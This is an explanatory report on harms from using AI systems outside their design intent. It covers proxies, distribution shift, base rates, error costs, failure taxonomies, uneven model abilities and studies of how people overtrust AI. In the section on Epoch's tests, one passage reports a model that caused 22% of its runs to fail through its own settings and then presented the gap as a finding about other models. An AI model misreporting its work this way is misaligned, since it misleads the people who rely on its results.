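# Using AI systems for tasks they were not designed for: how it happens and what harm follows

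## What it means to use an AI system outside its design

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that produces predictions, recommendations, text or actions. Most current systems learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. An AI system's maker builds and tests it for a particular purpose, but people regularly use it for another, usually because the new task looks much like the original one. For example, a driver assistance system steers and brakes but is designed for a driver who is watching the road. Some drivers treat the system as though it drove the car by itself, and take their hands off the wheel or even leave the driver's seat while the car is moving. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) uses this case to define misapplication risk, the risk that even an ideal system poses when people use it for a purpose, or in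 a manner, that its creators did not intend.

The word "ideal" in that definition distinguishes misapplication risk from the risks of poor data, unsuitable algorithms and coding errors, which Tan and colleagues list separately. A lane-keeping system with no defects is still dangerous if the driver's seat is empty. They say the size of the risk depends on whether the organisation behind the system can prevent, detect and stop such use. A car could slow to a halt when the driver's hands leave the wheel, although drivers can bypass such safeguards. A company that sells image recognition could look for inputs typical of a prohibited application and cut the customer off. Where a company relies on journalists and whistleblowers to notice misapplication, Tan and colleagues expect the vast majority of cases to go undetected, which is a reason to distrust any simple count of them.

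### The four parts of design intent

A system's design intent is the task, people, conditions and role in a decision that its maker built and tested it for. The people include both those who operate the system and those it assesses.

A hypothetical program reads short typed essays by pupils aged nine to eleven and estimates their reading level, so that a teacher can choose practice books. A school that uses the same score as a sign of dyslexia has changed the task. An evening college that runs the program on adults learning the language has changed the population. Using scanned handwriting instead of typed text changes the conditions, because the result then also depends on a text-recognition step that nobody tested with the program. A head teacher who uses the score alone to decide which pupils repeat a year has changed the program's role, even though the software, pupils and essays are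 the same.

A change of role is easy to overlook because nothing on the screen looks different. Tan and colleagues describe an automated essay scorer with slight inaccuracies, which matter little on ungraded homework but can make a student lose a university place in a national examination. They also describe a change of conditions, in which a self-driving car trained on Swedish data cannot identify a jumping kangaroo in Australia. They class the first case as an application risk and the second as a training-data risk, so their misapplication category is fairly narrow. It still makes sense to treat both cases alongside misapplication, because in all of them the maker's test results no longer describe what the system is doing, or no longer show that it does it well enough.

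Some makers record their design intent in a model card, a short document that accompanies a model. The template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) has three fields on intended use: primary uses, primary users and their expected expertise, and out-of-scope uses. The out-of-scope field is for situations in which someone might misapply the model, including related technologies or contexts that could cause confusion. None of the three fields explicitly covers how much weight the output should carry in a decision, which is what the head teacher misjudged in the example above. IBM's *Improper usage risk for AI* (2024) attributes the danger to people reusing a model without understanding its original data, design intent and goals.

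### Misapplication, malice and malfunction

Misapplication is using a system, without intending harm, for a task or in conditions it was not designed for. In malicious misuse, the user does intend harm, as when a fraudster clones a voice to steal a victim's money. People can misapply a system knowingly. A driver who bypasses a steering-wheel sensor knows that the maker wanted hands on the wheel, but does not want anyone to get hurt.

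Misapplication also differs from malfunction during proper use, in which the system fails at the job its maker built it for, among the people and in the conditions the maker planned for. The two can look identical from the outside, since the person harmed sees a wrong answer in both cases. The distinction between internal and external validity, which *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) applies to AI, helps to separate them. Internal validity is the extent to which a model's behaviour follows from intended design choices rather than confounding factors. External validity is the degree to which its performance carries over beyond the controlled conditions of training and testing. A misapplied system may have high internal validity but no external validity, in which case there is no fault in the code to repair.

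*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) classifies thousands of incidents from public databases by the use that led to the harm, regardless of whether the system worked. If someone used the system for its evident purpose, the harm counts as within purpose, even when it came from an error, a bias or the design itself. If the use did not fit that purpose, it counts as misuse, even when the system worked exactly as designed. This rule is clear, but it puts honest mistakes and fraud under the same label. A further code records whether the misuse was by the deployer (the organisation using the system), a user or a third party such as an attacker. This only partly separates mistakes from malice, because a user may be a harasser or may have misunderstood the tool.

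Real cases tend to mix the categories. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship ran aground. The malfunction started the accident, and over-reliance, meaning acceptance of a system's output more often than its accuracy warrants, let it continue. A crash with driver assistance can likewise involve an inattentive driver, a camera that missed an obstacle it should have detected, and advertising that overstated what the system could do. It is often more useful to ask which of these factors somebody could have changed than to look for a single cause.

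### The older vocabulary of automation research

Researchers studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before machine learning was common. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) distinguishes four ways people relate to automation. In use, operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. In misuse, they rely on it too much, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. In disuse, they neglect or underuse it. In abuse, designers automate functions, and managers introduce the automation, without due regard for the consequences for human performance.

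In this vocabulary, "misuse" can occur without bad intent and without a new task. If a crew stops monitoring an autopilot on an ordinary route, the task, people and conditions are all as planned, but the autopilot's role has changed from a supervised aid to the only pilot. Lee and See restate the idea in terms closer to misapplication as a whole, saying that people inadvertently violate critical assumptions and rely on the automation inappropriately. They explain much of this through trust, which can exceed what the system can do (overtrust) and can be more or less specific to a particular function. A person whose trust is not function-specific will see that a system is good at one function and extend the same confidence to a neighbouring one that nobody has checked.

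The category of abuse shifts attention from the operator to the designers and employers who decide how automation is used. Parasuraman and Riley argue that when designers automate whatever they can, the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation, which can promote both misuse and disuse. If an employer buys a screening tool and leaves one clerk to check a thousand results a day, the clerk will very likely rely on it too much, whatever the instructions require, and it would be odd to blame only the clerk.

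Disuse is outside this report's subject, but it limits the possible remedies, because a remedy for over-reliance that simply makes people distrust a tool may also stop them from using it where it works. Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse largely to false alarms, which often arise because designers set the alarm threshold without considering the base rate, the share of cases that really have the condition. Where the condition is rare, even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms, and people learn to ignore it.

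### Systems with no single task

All of this assumes that a system has a specific task. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is supplied for many tasks. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) traces the difficulty to training. Developers of a task-specific system start from examples that pair inputs with known correct answers. They can hold some of these back and use them to measure how well the finished system does the job it was built for. Such a test has a clear target and a bounded range of inputs, and other people can repeat it.

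A language model learns by filling in missing words in ordinary text. The internal representation it builds this way is useful for many tasks that nobody trained it to perform, so evaluators have no obvious target to test against. They measure broad capabilities such as reasoning instead, but Wang and colleagues think those scores are often quite weakly linked to performance on a particular real task. Fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose) and the wording of instructions can also change how the same model behaves on what seems to be the same task. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers typically cannot anticipate and test every possible use in open-ended domains.

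Listing a system's permitted uses does not settle what falls outside its design either, because it is unclear what counts as one use. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) gives the example of a system that looks very general if its use case is "social media" and much narrower if its use case is "next-token prediction". Yet the use determines the danger, and *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) describes, under "incomplete usage definition", how hard it is to identify a model's relevant risks when nobody has specified how, where and for what people will use it.

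Design intent then has to be inferred from the maker's usage policies, marketing, tests and interface, which can contradict one another. In October 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a licensed professional's involvement. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a note by the law firm Baker Donelson, pointed out that the tools would still answer legal and medical questions as before. Many users thought they would not, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*, although OpenAI had presented its GPT-5 model as a place to bring health queries. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, applies the restriction to building or offering tools that give such advice to others. Customers also may not automate high-stakes actions in areas such as medicine, employment and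 migration without human review, though OpenAI may grant approved partners exceptions to some of its restrictions.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* reports that over 230 million people ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions every week. The company invites users to connect their medical records, get help with test results and compare insurance options, but says the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) also forbid users to use output about a person for any purpose that might affect that person legally or materially, such as insurance or medical decisions. Read literally, this rule would apply to a user who chooses an insurance plan with the help of the feature that OpenAI advertises for that purpose. The company probably had in mind institutions that make decisions about other people, but the wording isn't limited to them.

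In its terms for the consumer version of its chatbot, Copilot, Microsoft (2025) described it as "for entertainment purposes only" and told users not to rely on it for important advice. The same terms also cover shopping and automated tasks on the user's behalf. ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms* reports that Microsoft has since confirmed that the wording needs updating. Few people would conclude from that wording that every serious question to Copilot had been a misapplication.

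Terms of this kind are a poor guide to design intent because makers of language models use them to shift liability to users, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes. The other signs deserve more weight. A maker's tests show what it had grounds to believe the model could do, while its marketing and interface show what it led people to expect. A use that the maker invites but has not tested is harder to judge, because the user has followed every cue and there is still no evidence that the system can do the task. EU law's counterpart to design intent is the "intended purpose", which depends on what the maker states.

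The problem is easier to handle once someone builds a product on the model. Wang and colleagues argue that concrete harms become visible only when a model is combined with an application. A hospital that adapts a language model to draft discharge letters for physicians to correct has given the model a task, a population, conditions and a role, so if the physicians stop correcting the letters, one can say exactly how the use has changed.

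### Kinds of harm and kinds of evidence

Physical harm is injury, illness or death, as when a car that nobody is supervising hits a pedestrian. Ethical harm is a wrong to a person's rights, dignity or fair treatment, whether or not injury follows, as when police arrest an innocent man because they treated a possible face match as an identification. Social harm falls on a group or on shared institutions. Tan and colleagues give the example of welfare services that replace human agents with automated ones trained on the prestige form of a language. This may shut out the people who most need help and speak only a colloquial form. One incident can involve all three types of harm, and psychological and economic losses may accompany any of them. Allmendinger and colleagues use a more detailed coding scheme from the OECD, an intergovernmental body, which lists reputational and environmental harm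 separately, among others, and also allows several types per incident.

The evidence on these harms includes theory, experiments and tests of deployed systems. Theory can explain why a system that works on one task should fail on a similar one, but it can't establish how often that happens. Experiments are better at isolating causes because researchers can vary a single factor and watch how people respond, although the participants seldom have much at stake. Testing a deployed system at a new hospital directly measures the loss of accuracy, but not the harm to patients, since a clinician may catch a wrong output before it injures anyone.

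Safety investigators can reconstruct a crash in great detail, including how the driver's conduct and the maker's choices combined, but they tend to pick grave cases, which reveal little about ordinary use. Courts and public inquiries can compel documents and testimony that companies and agencies would otherwise withhold, but a complaint contains only allegations, and many lawsuits end without a finding. Incident databases are useful for seeing the range of things that go wrong. However, they rely on media coverage, as Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge of their own data, so they miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking organisations. The coding also treats a harm alleged in a lawsuit as a reported harm. Nor do the databases record how many times people used a system without incident. Surveys can partly fill that gap, for instance by estimating how many people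 ask a chatbot health questions, but they depend on what respondents remember and are willing to admit.

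## Why a system that works on one task can fail on a similar one

An AI system usually keeps running without an error message when its task, population, conditions or role changes, even though the maker's tests no longer apply. The program that estimates pupils' reading level, for example, would also return a level for a shopping list, because the list is text too.

### A proxy that suited only the first task

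Most machine learning systems learn from recorded outcomes. When nobody records what people care about, developers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Whether the proxy is good enough depends on how people use the system's output.

Suppose a police force trains a model on past arrests to predict how many holding cells it will need next year. Arrest data suits this task because the number of cells needed depends on the number of arrests. A commander then uses the same forecasts to find out where crime is worst. Arrests are now a proxy for crime, and they depend partly on where officers already patrol. If two districts each have 100 offences a year, officers might make arrests for 40 in the heavily patrolled district and 20 in the other. The model may forecast both arrest figures perfectly, but a commander who treats them as measures of crime will wrongly conclude that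 the first district is twice as dangerous. Sending more patrols there would raise its arrests further and seem to confirm the forecast. An American health algorithm similarly used the cost of care as a proxy for medical need.

A proxy can also fail when the new task is only slightly more demanding. SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark for AI coding agents, checks whether an agent's code passes the tests that came with the human programmers' own solution. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried agents from early 2025 on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but was unusable as it stood, because of problems with test coverage, formatting or general quality. Passing the tests is therefore a reasonable proxy for whether code works, but a worse one for whether a project can accept it. Eighteen tasks is a small sample and agents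 have improved a great deal since, but working code and acceptable code are different standards whichever agent wrote the code.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) describes this problem using terms from the social sciences. A construct is something that cannot be observed directly, such as socioeconomic status or teacher quality. To measure it, developers have to assume that something observable reflects it, for example that income reflects socioeconomic status. Construct validity is the extent to which the resulting numbers capture the construct.

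Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into several checks, which can be applied to the school that treats a low reading score as a sign of dyslexia. The idea has face validity, meaning that it looks plausible, because many dyslexic children read poorly. The score may also have some convergent validity, meaning that it agrees with established measures of the same thing. It has poor discriminant validity because it also picks up things it should not. A child who is new to the language, has missed a year of school or needs glasses may also get a low score. Content validity, or coverage of everything that belongs to the construct, is also weak, because it is hard to tell from a short typed essay how a child connects letters with sounds. These problems don't make the score useless for choosing practice books. The program is reliable in that it gives the same essay the same score every time,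 but it can do that and still measure the wrong thing.

### The portability trap

An algorithm designed for one social context may be inaccurate or harmful in another. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) call the failure to understand this the "portability trap". Programmers reuse code to save time, and a routine that sorts names will sort street addresses just as well. Selbst and colleagues argue that this habit misleads people when the software makes judgements about human beings.

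Reusing a system in a different social setting is one of five traps that Selbst and colleagues connect with abstraction, the practice of describing a system by its inputs and outputs while leaving out the people and institutions around it. Described this way, predicting who will repay a loan and predicting who will turn up for trial are the same problem, since both sort people into two groups based on past cases. The description leaves out that banks and courts record outcomes differently, that a wrong prediction can deny one person a loan and another their liberty, and that the law sets different standards of fair treatment for each.

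Reusing a model for a new task can work. Developers routinely take a vision model trained on everyday photographs and train it further on a small set of specialised images. General-purpose models also depend on skills carrying over from one kind of text to another. But a careful developer tests the model on the new task. The mistake is to skip that test because the old results seem to apply to the new task.

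### Different people and different conditions

Even when a system predicts the same quantity, the population or conditions may change. A model learns how inputs relate to correct answers in its training data. Sometimes only the mix of inputs changes, which statisticians call covariate shift. The reading program might give erratic estimates at a rural school because its training data included few essays about farming. Training it on more such essays would probably solve the problem.

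Concept shift, a change in the relationship between inputs and correct answers, is harder to deal with. Short sentences and simple words from a nine-year-old suggest an early stage of reading. An adult who reads novels in Spanish and is learning English may write the same sentences, but the correct estimate of that adult's reading is different. Training the program on more children's essays would not help. The program would need information about who wrote the essay, and its maker would need adults' results to train it on.

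Tests can miss such changes if they vary the wrong thing. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers tried to measure the robustness of image-recognition models by artificially distorting the test pictures. Other researchers then found that the models could not cope with natural changes, such as different lighting or poses. Those models are now old, but the difficulty is general, because whoever designs a robustness test has to guess what will be different in the new setting.

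### The same detector at a lower base rate

A change in the base rate, which is how common the thing being detected is, can ruin a detector's usefulness even when nothing else changes. Suppose an exam board has software that flags 90% of cheats (its sensitivity) and does not flag 95% of honest candidates (its specificity). At first the board runs it only on candidates reported by invigilators, 20% of whom cheated. The board is pleased with the results and starts running the software on all candidates, only 1% of whom cheat.

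Among 1,000 reported candidates, 200 cheated. The software flags 90% of them, or 180, and 5% of the 800 honest candidates, or 40, so 180 of its 220 alarms are correct. Among 1,000 candidates from the whole population, only 10 cheated. The software flags 9 of them and 5% of the 990 honest candidates, or about 50, so only 9 of its roughly 59 alarms are correct.

| Per 1,000 candidates | 20% cheated | 1% cheated |
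|---|---|---|
| Cheats the software flags | 180 | 9 |
| Cheats it misses | 20 | 1 |
| Honest candidates it flags | 40 | about 50 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 82% | 15% |
| Share of all candidates it classifies correctly | 94% | 95% |

The share of alarms that are correct is the positive predictive value (PPV). With every quantity written as a fraction, the general formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

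This gives 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or 82%, for the reported candidates and 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or 15%, for the whole population. More than half of this software's alarms are false whenever the base rate is below about 5%.

Overall accuracy, shown in the last row of the table, rises slightly when the board extends the software to everyone, because most candidates are honest and the software is better at clearing honest candidates than at catching cheats. A board that monitored only this figure would conclude that the expansion had gone well. Getting back to a PPV of 82% at a base rate of 1% would require a specificity of 99.8%, with only about 2 of the 990 honest candidates wrongly flagged. That is roughly a 25-fold cut in false alarms, far more than a routine update is likely to deliver.

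A low base rate makes the software's alarms less reliable, but it makes the absence of an alarm slightly better evidence of honesty. In the whole population, about 99.9% of the people it does not flag are honest, compared with 97% among the reported candidates. All these figures assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which is often optimistic. Invigilators tend to report blatant cheating, and the subtler cases among everyone else are probably harder for software to detect as well.

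### Poorer inputs

Developers often test their systems on clean inputs, while operators use whatever they have. Police forces, for example, have run blurred photographs and even sketches through face recognition. These systems typically return a best guess even when the input contains too little information to support one.

Poor inputs can cause systematic errors as well as random ones. If the school feeds scanned handwriting into its reading program, the text-recognition step will misread some words, and the program may count them as the child's mistakes. Children with untidy handwriting would then get lower scores than equally good readers who write neatly. Averaging several essays by the same child would not remove the error, because the misread words would lower the score each time.

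Raji and colleagues classify cases like these as "unanticipated interactions", in which people use a system in ways its designers did not plan for. They argue that designers can pre-empt such misuse with instructions, warnings or error conditions, and that a system without them does not function properly. This counts as malfunction some of what would otherwise be the operator's misuse. The argument is fair where the maker could easily have foreseen the poor input and made the software reject it, but less convincing where the system cannot recognise the problem or the operator read the warning and went ahead anyway.

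### Different costs of error

Many systems compute a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a false alarm does harm F, a missed case does harm M, and the system's probabilities are accurate, it should raise an alarm when the probability of the condition is greater than F / (F + M).

Giving a child an easy practice book by mistake does little harm, but overlooking a struggling reader is more serious. If the second mistake is four times as bad as the first, a child should get the book if the probability that they are struggling is above 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. Making a child repeat a year by mistake is much worse. If it is nine times as bad as wrongly letting a child move up, the threshold for repeating the year should be 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%. A child with a 50% probability of struggling should therefore get the book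 but not repeat the year. If the program displays only "struggling" or "not struggling", with a threshold suited to practice books, the head teacher cannot see that the two decisions need different answers.

In principle an operator can solve this problem by changing the threshold, but operators do not always know that they should. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California used Amazon's face recognition service, Rekognition, to compare members of the US Congress with a database of police mugshots. At the default setting the service produced false matches for 28 members, a disproportionate share of them people of colour. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%. But according to Raji and colleagues, the company had promoted the service with thresholds of 80% or 85% and had left its advice to use higher ones in manuals that users did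 not read. At least one police customer said it had not known it needed to change the default.

### From hint to proof

People can give an output more or less weight while the threshold stays the same. Suppose the exam board runs the software on the whole population and treats each alarm as a reason to look further, using a second check that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently. Of the candidates flagged, the second check would clear about 47 of the 50 or so who were honest and confirm about 8 of the 9 who cheated. Around 77% of the remaining accusations would be correct. If the board instead treats the first alarm as proof, about 85% of the people it punishes are innocent, even though the software performs identically in both cases.

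The improvement depends on the second check being independent. Running the same program on the same exam paper again will give the same answer, and an examiner who knows that the software flagged a candidate may look for reasons to agree with it. The checker also needs the authority and knowledge to overrule the output. Idaho's state government used a formula to set limits on assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Its builders had thrown out two-thirds of their historical records because of data entry errors and figures that made no sense. People could appeal against a cut, but in practice the formula's output was final. According to a description that Raji and colleagues quote, the officials who heard the appeals would say it was "beyond my authority and my expertise" to question the result.

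### Raji and colleagues' taxonomy of failures

All of these mechanisms start from a system that worked on its first task, but Raji and colleagues warn against taking that for granted. They argue that academics and policymakers debate whether AI is fair, explainable or open to abuse while assuming that it does what its makers promise. Audits of hiring software, for instance, tend to check whether it selects enough applicants from protected groups, and rarely mention whether anyone has validated its predictions of job performance.

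To challenge that assumption, they used a public list of AI incidents and controversies compiled by journalism professionals. From more than 800 cases, they kept the 283 in which the technology was claimed to be AI, machine learning or data-driven and its failure caused the reported harm. These cases dated from 2012 to 2021. They labelled each case with the element that had failed or the cause of the failure, revised the labels over several rounds, and grouped them into four families.

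| Family | Types of failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible; practically impossible | Inferring "criminality" from a photograph of a face |
| Engineering failures | Poor design; poor implementation; missing safety features | A smoke and carbon monoxide alarm that a wave of the hand could switch off by accident |
| Post-deployment failures | Lack of robustness; adversarial attacks; unanticipated interactions | A search engine that answered a question about seizures with a list of things not to do |
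| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capabilities; misrepresented capabilities | An "AI" bookkeeping service in which human accountants did most of the work |

The 283 cases come from press reports, so they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, and they predate today's general-purpose models. The taxonomy is more useful as a list of things to check before reusing a system. Post-deployment failures are the closest to misapplication, since they appear when a system is exposed to people or conditions its designers did not foresee. Communication failures help explain why operators choose the wrong task. The taxonomy includes a simple form of deception, in which a seller markets a product for a purpose the seller knows it cannot reliably serve. A customer who believes the seller may misapply the system while following the sales material exactly.

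### Are some tasks impossible for any system?

The taxonomy's boldest claim is that no AI system could ever do certain tasks. If that is true, using AI for such a task is a mistake that testing and retraining cannot correct. Raji and colleagues admit that arguments of this type sometimes rest on philosophical or morally contested grounds, which makes them hard to use in practice. The two types of impossible task also need separate treatment, because one is closer to being possible than the other.

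A task can be called conceptually impossible if the available data has no plausible connection to what is being predicted. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper on predicting criminality from faces, which they claimed could be done "with no racial bias". Critics replied in an open letter that the only plausible link between a person's appearance and their propensity to commit crime comes from bias in the category of "criminality" itself.

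Such a model could probably beat chance, because a face carries some information about a person's likely record. Young men have more convictions than elderly women, and police arrest members of some groups more readily than others. But beating chance would show only that the model can predict convictions. No dataset labels people by an inborn disposition to crime, so no test score could show that the model had detected one. This part of the impossibility claim is conceptual, so more data or a better model would not change it.

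Emotion recognition, which Raji and colleagues put in the same group, is a less clear case. They cite the criticism that these systems rely on crude categories of emotion and wrongly assume that expressions mean the same in every culture. Both objections are at least partly empirical. Researchers can measure how far expressions differ between cultures, and a system that also used a person's words, voice and circumstances would have more information than one that used only the face. Predicting whether observers would describe a face as angry is also feasible, although an employer who bought such a system to find out what staff really feel would be misapplying it. Reading a person's feelings from the face alone may be impossible, but that claim concerns one input and one target, and does not cover everything that vendors sell as emotion recognition.

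Practically impossible tasks are those for which adequate data does not exist. Raji and colleagues' main example is predictive policing. They say that accurate data about when and where crimes occur does not exist and never will, because victims report some crimes more than others and police find more crime where they look for it. A better algorithm would only reproduce the distorted records more faithfully, but better data might partly solve the problem. Police learn of nearly all car thefts where insurers require a report, and victim surveys can reveal how much other crime goes unreported. "Never" is therefore too strong for some offences, but it seems about right for drug possession, because police records of it mostly show where officers have searched.

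Raji and colleagues accept that a task can be practically impossible for one group of developers and feasible for another. Their medical example is IBM's Watson, which was meant to support cancer treatment but struggled to extract the timing of therapies from doctors' fragmented notes. Language models have since become far better at reading free text, which makes this less of an obstacle, but they still can't recover a date that nobody wrote down.

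People can identify which kind of obstacle they face by asking what record would prove a prediction wrong. If nobody can describe one even in principle, as with an inborn criminal disposition, the task is conceptually confused. If people can describe the record but nobody keeps it, the remedy is to collect data, which may be expensive or unlawful. If the record exists and the system still predicts it badly, a better model may succeed, unless the outcome depends on events that have not yet happened. Impressive published results do not always show that a system can do the task. Raji and colleagues cite Kapoor and Narayanan, who found that published predictions of civil wars failed when other researchers tried to reproduce them.

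### Uneven ability in current models

Today's general-purpose models can do many things that seemed out of reach in 2022, but their abilities remain very uneven, even between tasks within the same job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much AI agents contribute to the company's own research. From August to mid-October 2026, the agents succeeded without human help at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these figures along with OpenAI's estimate that, in October, agents completed unaided 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

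The March figure may not be strictly comparable, because OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. Harder coding assignments could also explain the gap between 79% and 25%. Even so, if a manager has watched an agent catch problems in training runs for a month, that record would be a very poor guide to whether the agent should write serving code.

A high general score also does not guarantee that a model can do a particular job unaided. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra have the top two scores on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both of them and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

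A higher general score does not guarantee a better result in a particular field. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that an earlier OpenAI model scored two points higher than Fable 5.1 on Epoch's general index but three points lower on software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks from 11 fields but judged it bad at software engineering.

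A system can fail on a similar task partly because a benchmark score is only a proxy. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, note that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. They instead graded each piece of work against the requirements that a human employee would have to meet. The best models at the time met 65% of these requirements, which still counted as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement.

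Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable basic chart on its first attempt so often that Epoch dropped the task from the test and now partly automates it. But when the same model had to design a graphic in Epoch's style, with many examples to follow, it crammed in so much information that the result was hard to read. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do, although its own settings had caused them.

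## Experiments on how people judge and supervise AI

Uneven ability does less harm if people know where a system fails, or at least notice when it does. Researchers have tested whether people can do either. In some experiments, they show people a few of a system's answers and ask what else it can do. In others, they give people a system that is sometimes wrong and record whether they follow its answers.

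### Guessing from a few answers

Before giving a chatbot a new task, people try a few questions and form an impression, but they rarely look up test results. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this step the human generalisation function. It takes one question and the model's answer, and returns a person's belief that the same model will answer a different question correctly.

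They begin with two ways of scoring a model. In a conventional test, the tester fixes the questions in advance:

Performance on a fixed test = Σ p(x) t(x, f(x))

Here x is a question and f(x) is the model's answer. The value of t is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and p(x) is the share of the test that the question makes up. When people choose the questions, the shares depend on what they believe about the model:

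Performance on the questions people choose = Σ h(x|f) t(x, f(x))

The only difference is that h(x|f), the share of question x among the questions people give to model f, replaces p(x). A better model gets more questions right, but people may also give it more questions that it can't answer.

Vafa and colleagues imagine two models. One can only do arithmetic. The other can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who tries both correctly concludes that the first is good only for arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that the second is good at mathematics in general.

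| | Arithmetic-only model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a fixed test of all 300 questions | 33% | 67% |
| Questions the user gives it | 100 | 300 |
| Score on those questions | 100% | 67% |
| Wrong answers the user receives | 0 | 100 |

The better model does at least as well as the weaker one on every question, but it scores lower on the questions it receives. It gives the user 200 right answers instead of 100. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the user would still have been better off with the weaker model.

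Vafa and colleagues prove that this reversal is possible for any two models where one can answer everything the other can, provided neither gets every question right or every question wrong. The proof assumes only that people might give the better model the questions it fails. The researchers ran a survey to find out whether people actually do this.

Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, which cover subjects such as law, literature and logic. In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that were likely to change people's estimates, and concentrated the survey on those. They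 collected 18,972 examples.

People's revisions followed a pattern. Given one pair of questions that changed people's minds and one that did not, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the earlier answer was right. Mistakes also seem to affect people more than successes do. BERT's predicted chance of a revision averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

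People often drew wrong conclusions about what a model could do from its answers to other questions. Respondents who saw a correct answer to an economics problem became more confident that the model could do basic arithmetic, but Llama-2, an open model from 2023, got the economics problem right and the arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of football players through a series of position swaps and then failed on an almost identical puzzle.

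Vafa and colleagues then compared the beliefs that BERT predicted with the actual answers of eight models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, OpenAI's GPT-4 fitted people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they counted wrong answers so heavily that a sensible user would need to be 99% sure before using the model, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, came first with 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse where mistakes have serious consequences, because people become too confident in them.

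This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the gap between first and last is only 0.013, the result rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the beliefs are BERT's estimates. At the 99% threshold, the score is also almost entirely an average over the questions a model gets wrong, so making fewer mistakes does not improve it. GPT-4 made fewer mistakes than Alpaca, but the scores imply that people would have given both models roughly the same chance, a little over 60%, of being right on the questions they got wrong.

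All eight models are now old, and current ones would answer most of these benchmark questions correctly, so the ranking is out of date. But Epoch AI's tests of 2026 models on its own work showed that models' abilities are still uneven. Later experiments have looked more closely at which features of a task people use to guess what an AI can do.

### Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

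One such feature is how difficult the task would be for a person. Difficulty predicts human performance well, since a pupil who cannot add fractions will probably struggle with algebra. Dreyfuss and Raux (*Human Learning about AI*, 2024) tested whether people apply the same reasoning to AI, a habit they call human projection.

One study used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems and the average person 67%. But whether ChatGPT solved a problem was unrelated to how hard people found it, and it did worse than people on the easy problems.

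The researchers then paid participants to predict whether ChatGPT (911 participants) or a randomly chosen person (222 participants) would solve certain problems. As the problems became harder for people, the predictions for ChatGPT fell about half as steeply as those for a person. Participants evidently realised that an AI differs from a person, but their predictions for ChatGPT should not have fallen at all on these problems. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when they saw it fail an easy problem than a hard one, and gained more when they saw it solve a hard problem than an easy one.

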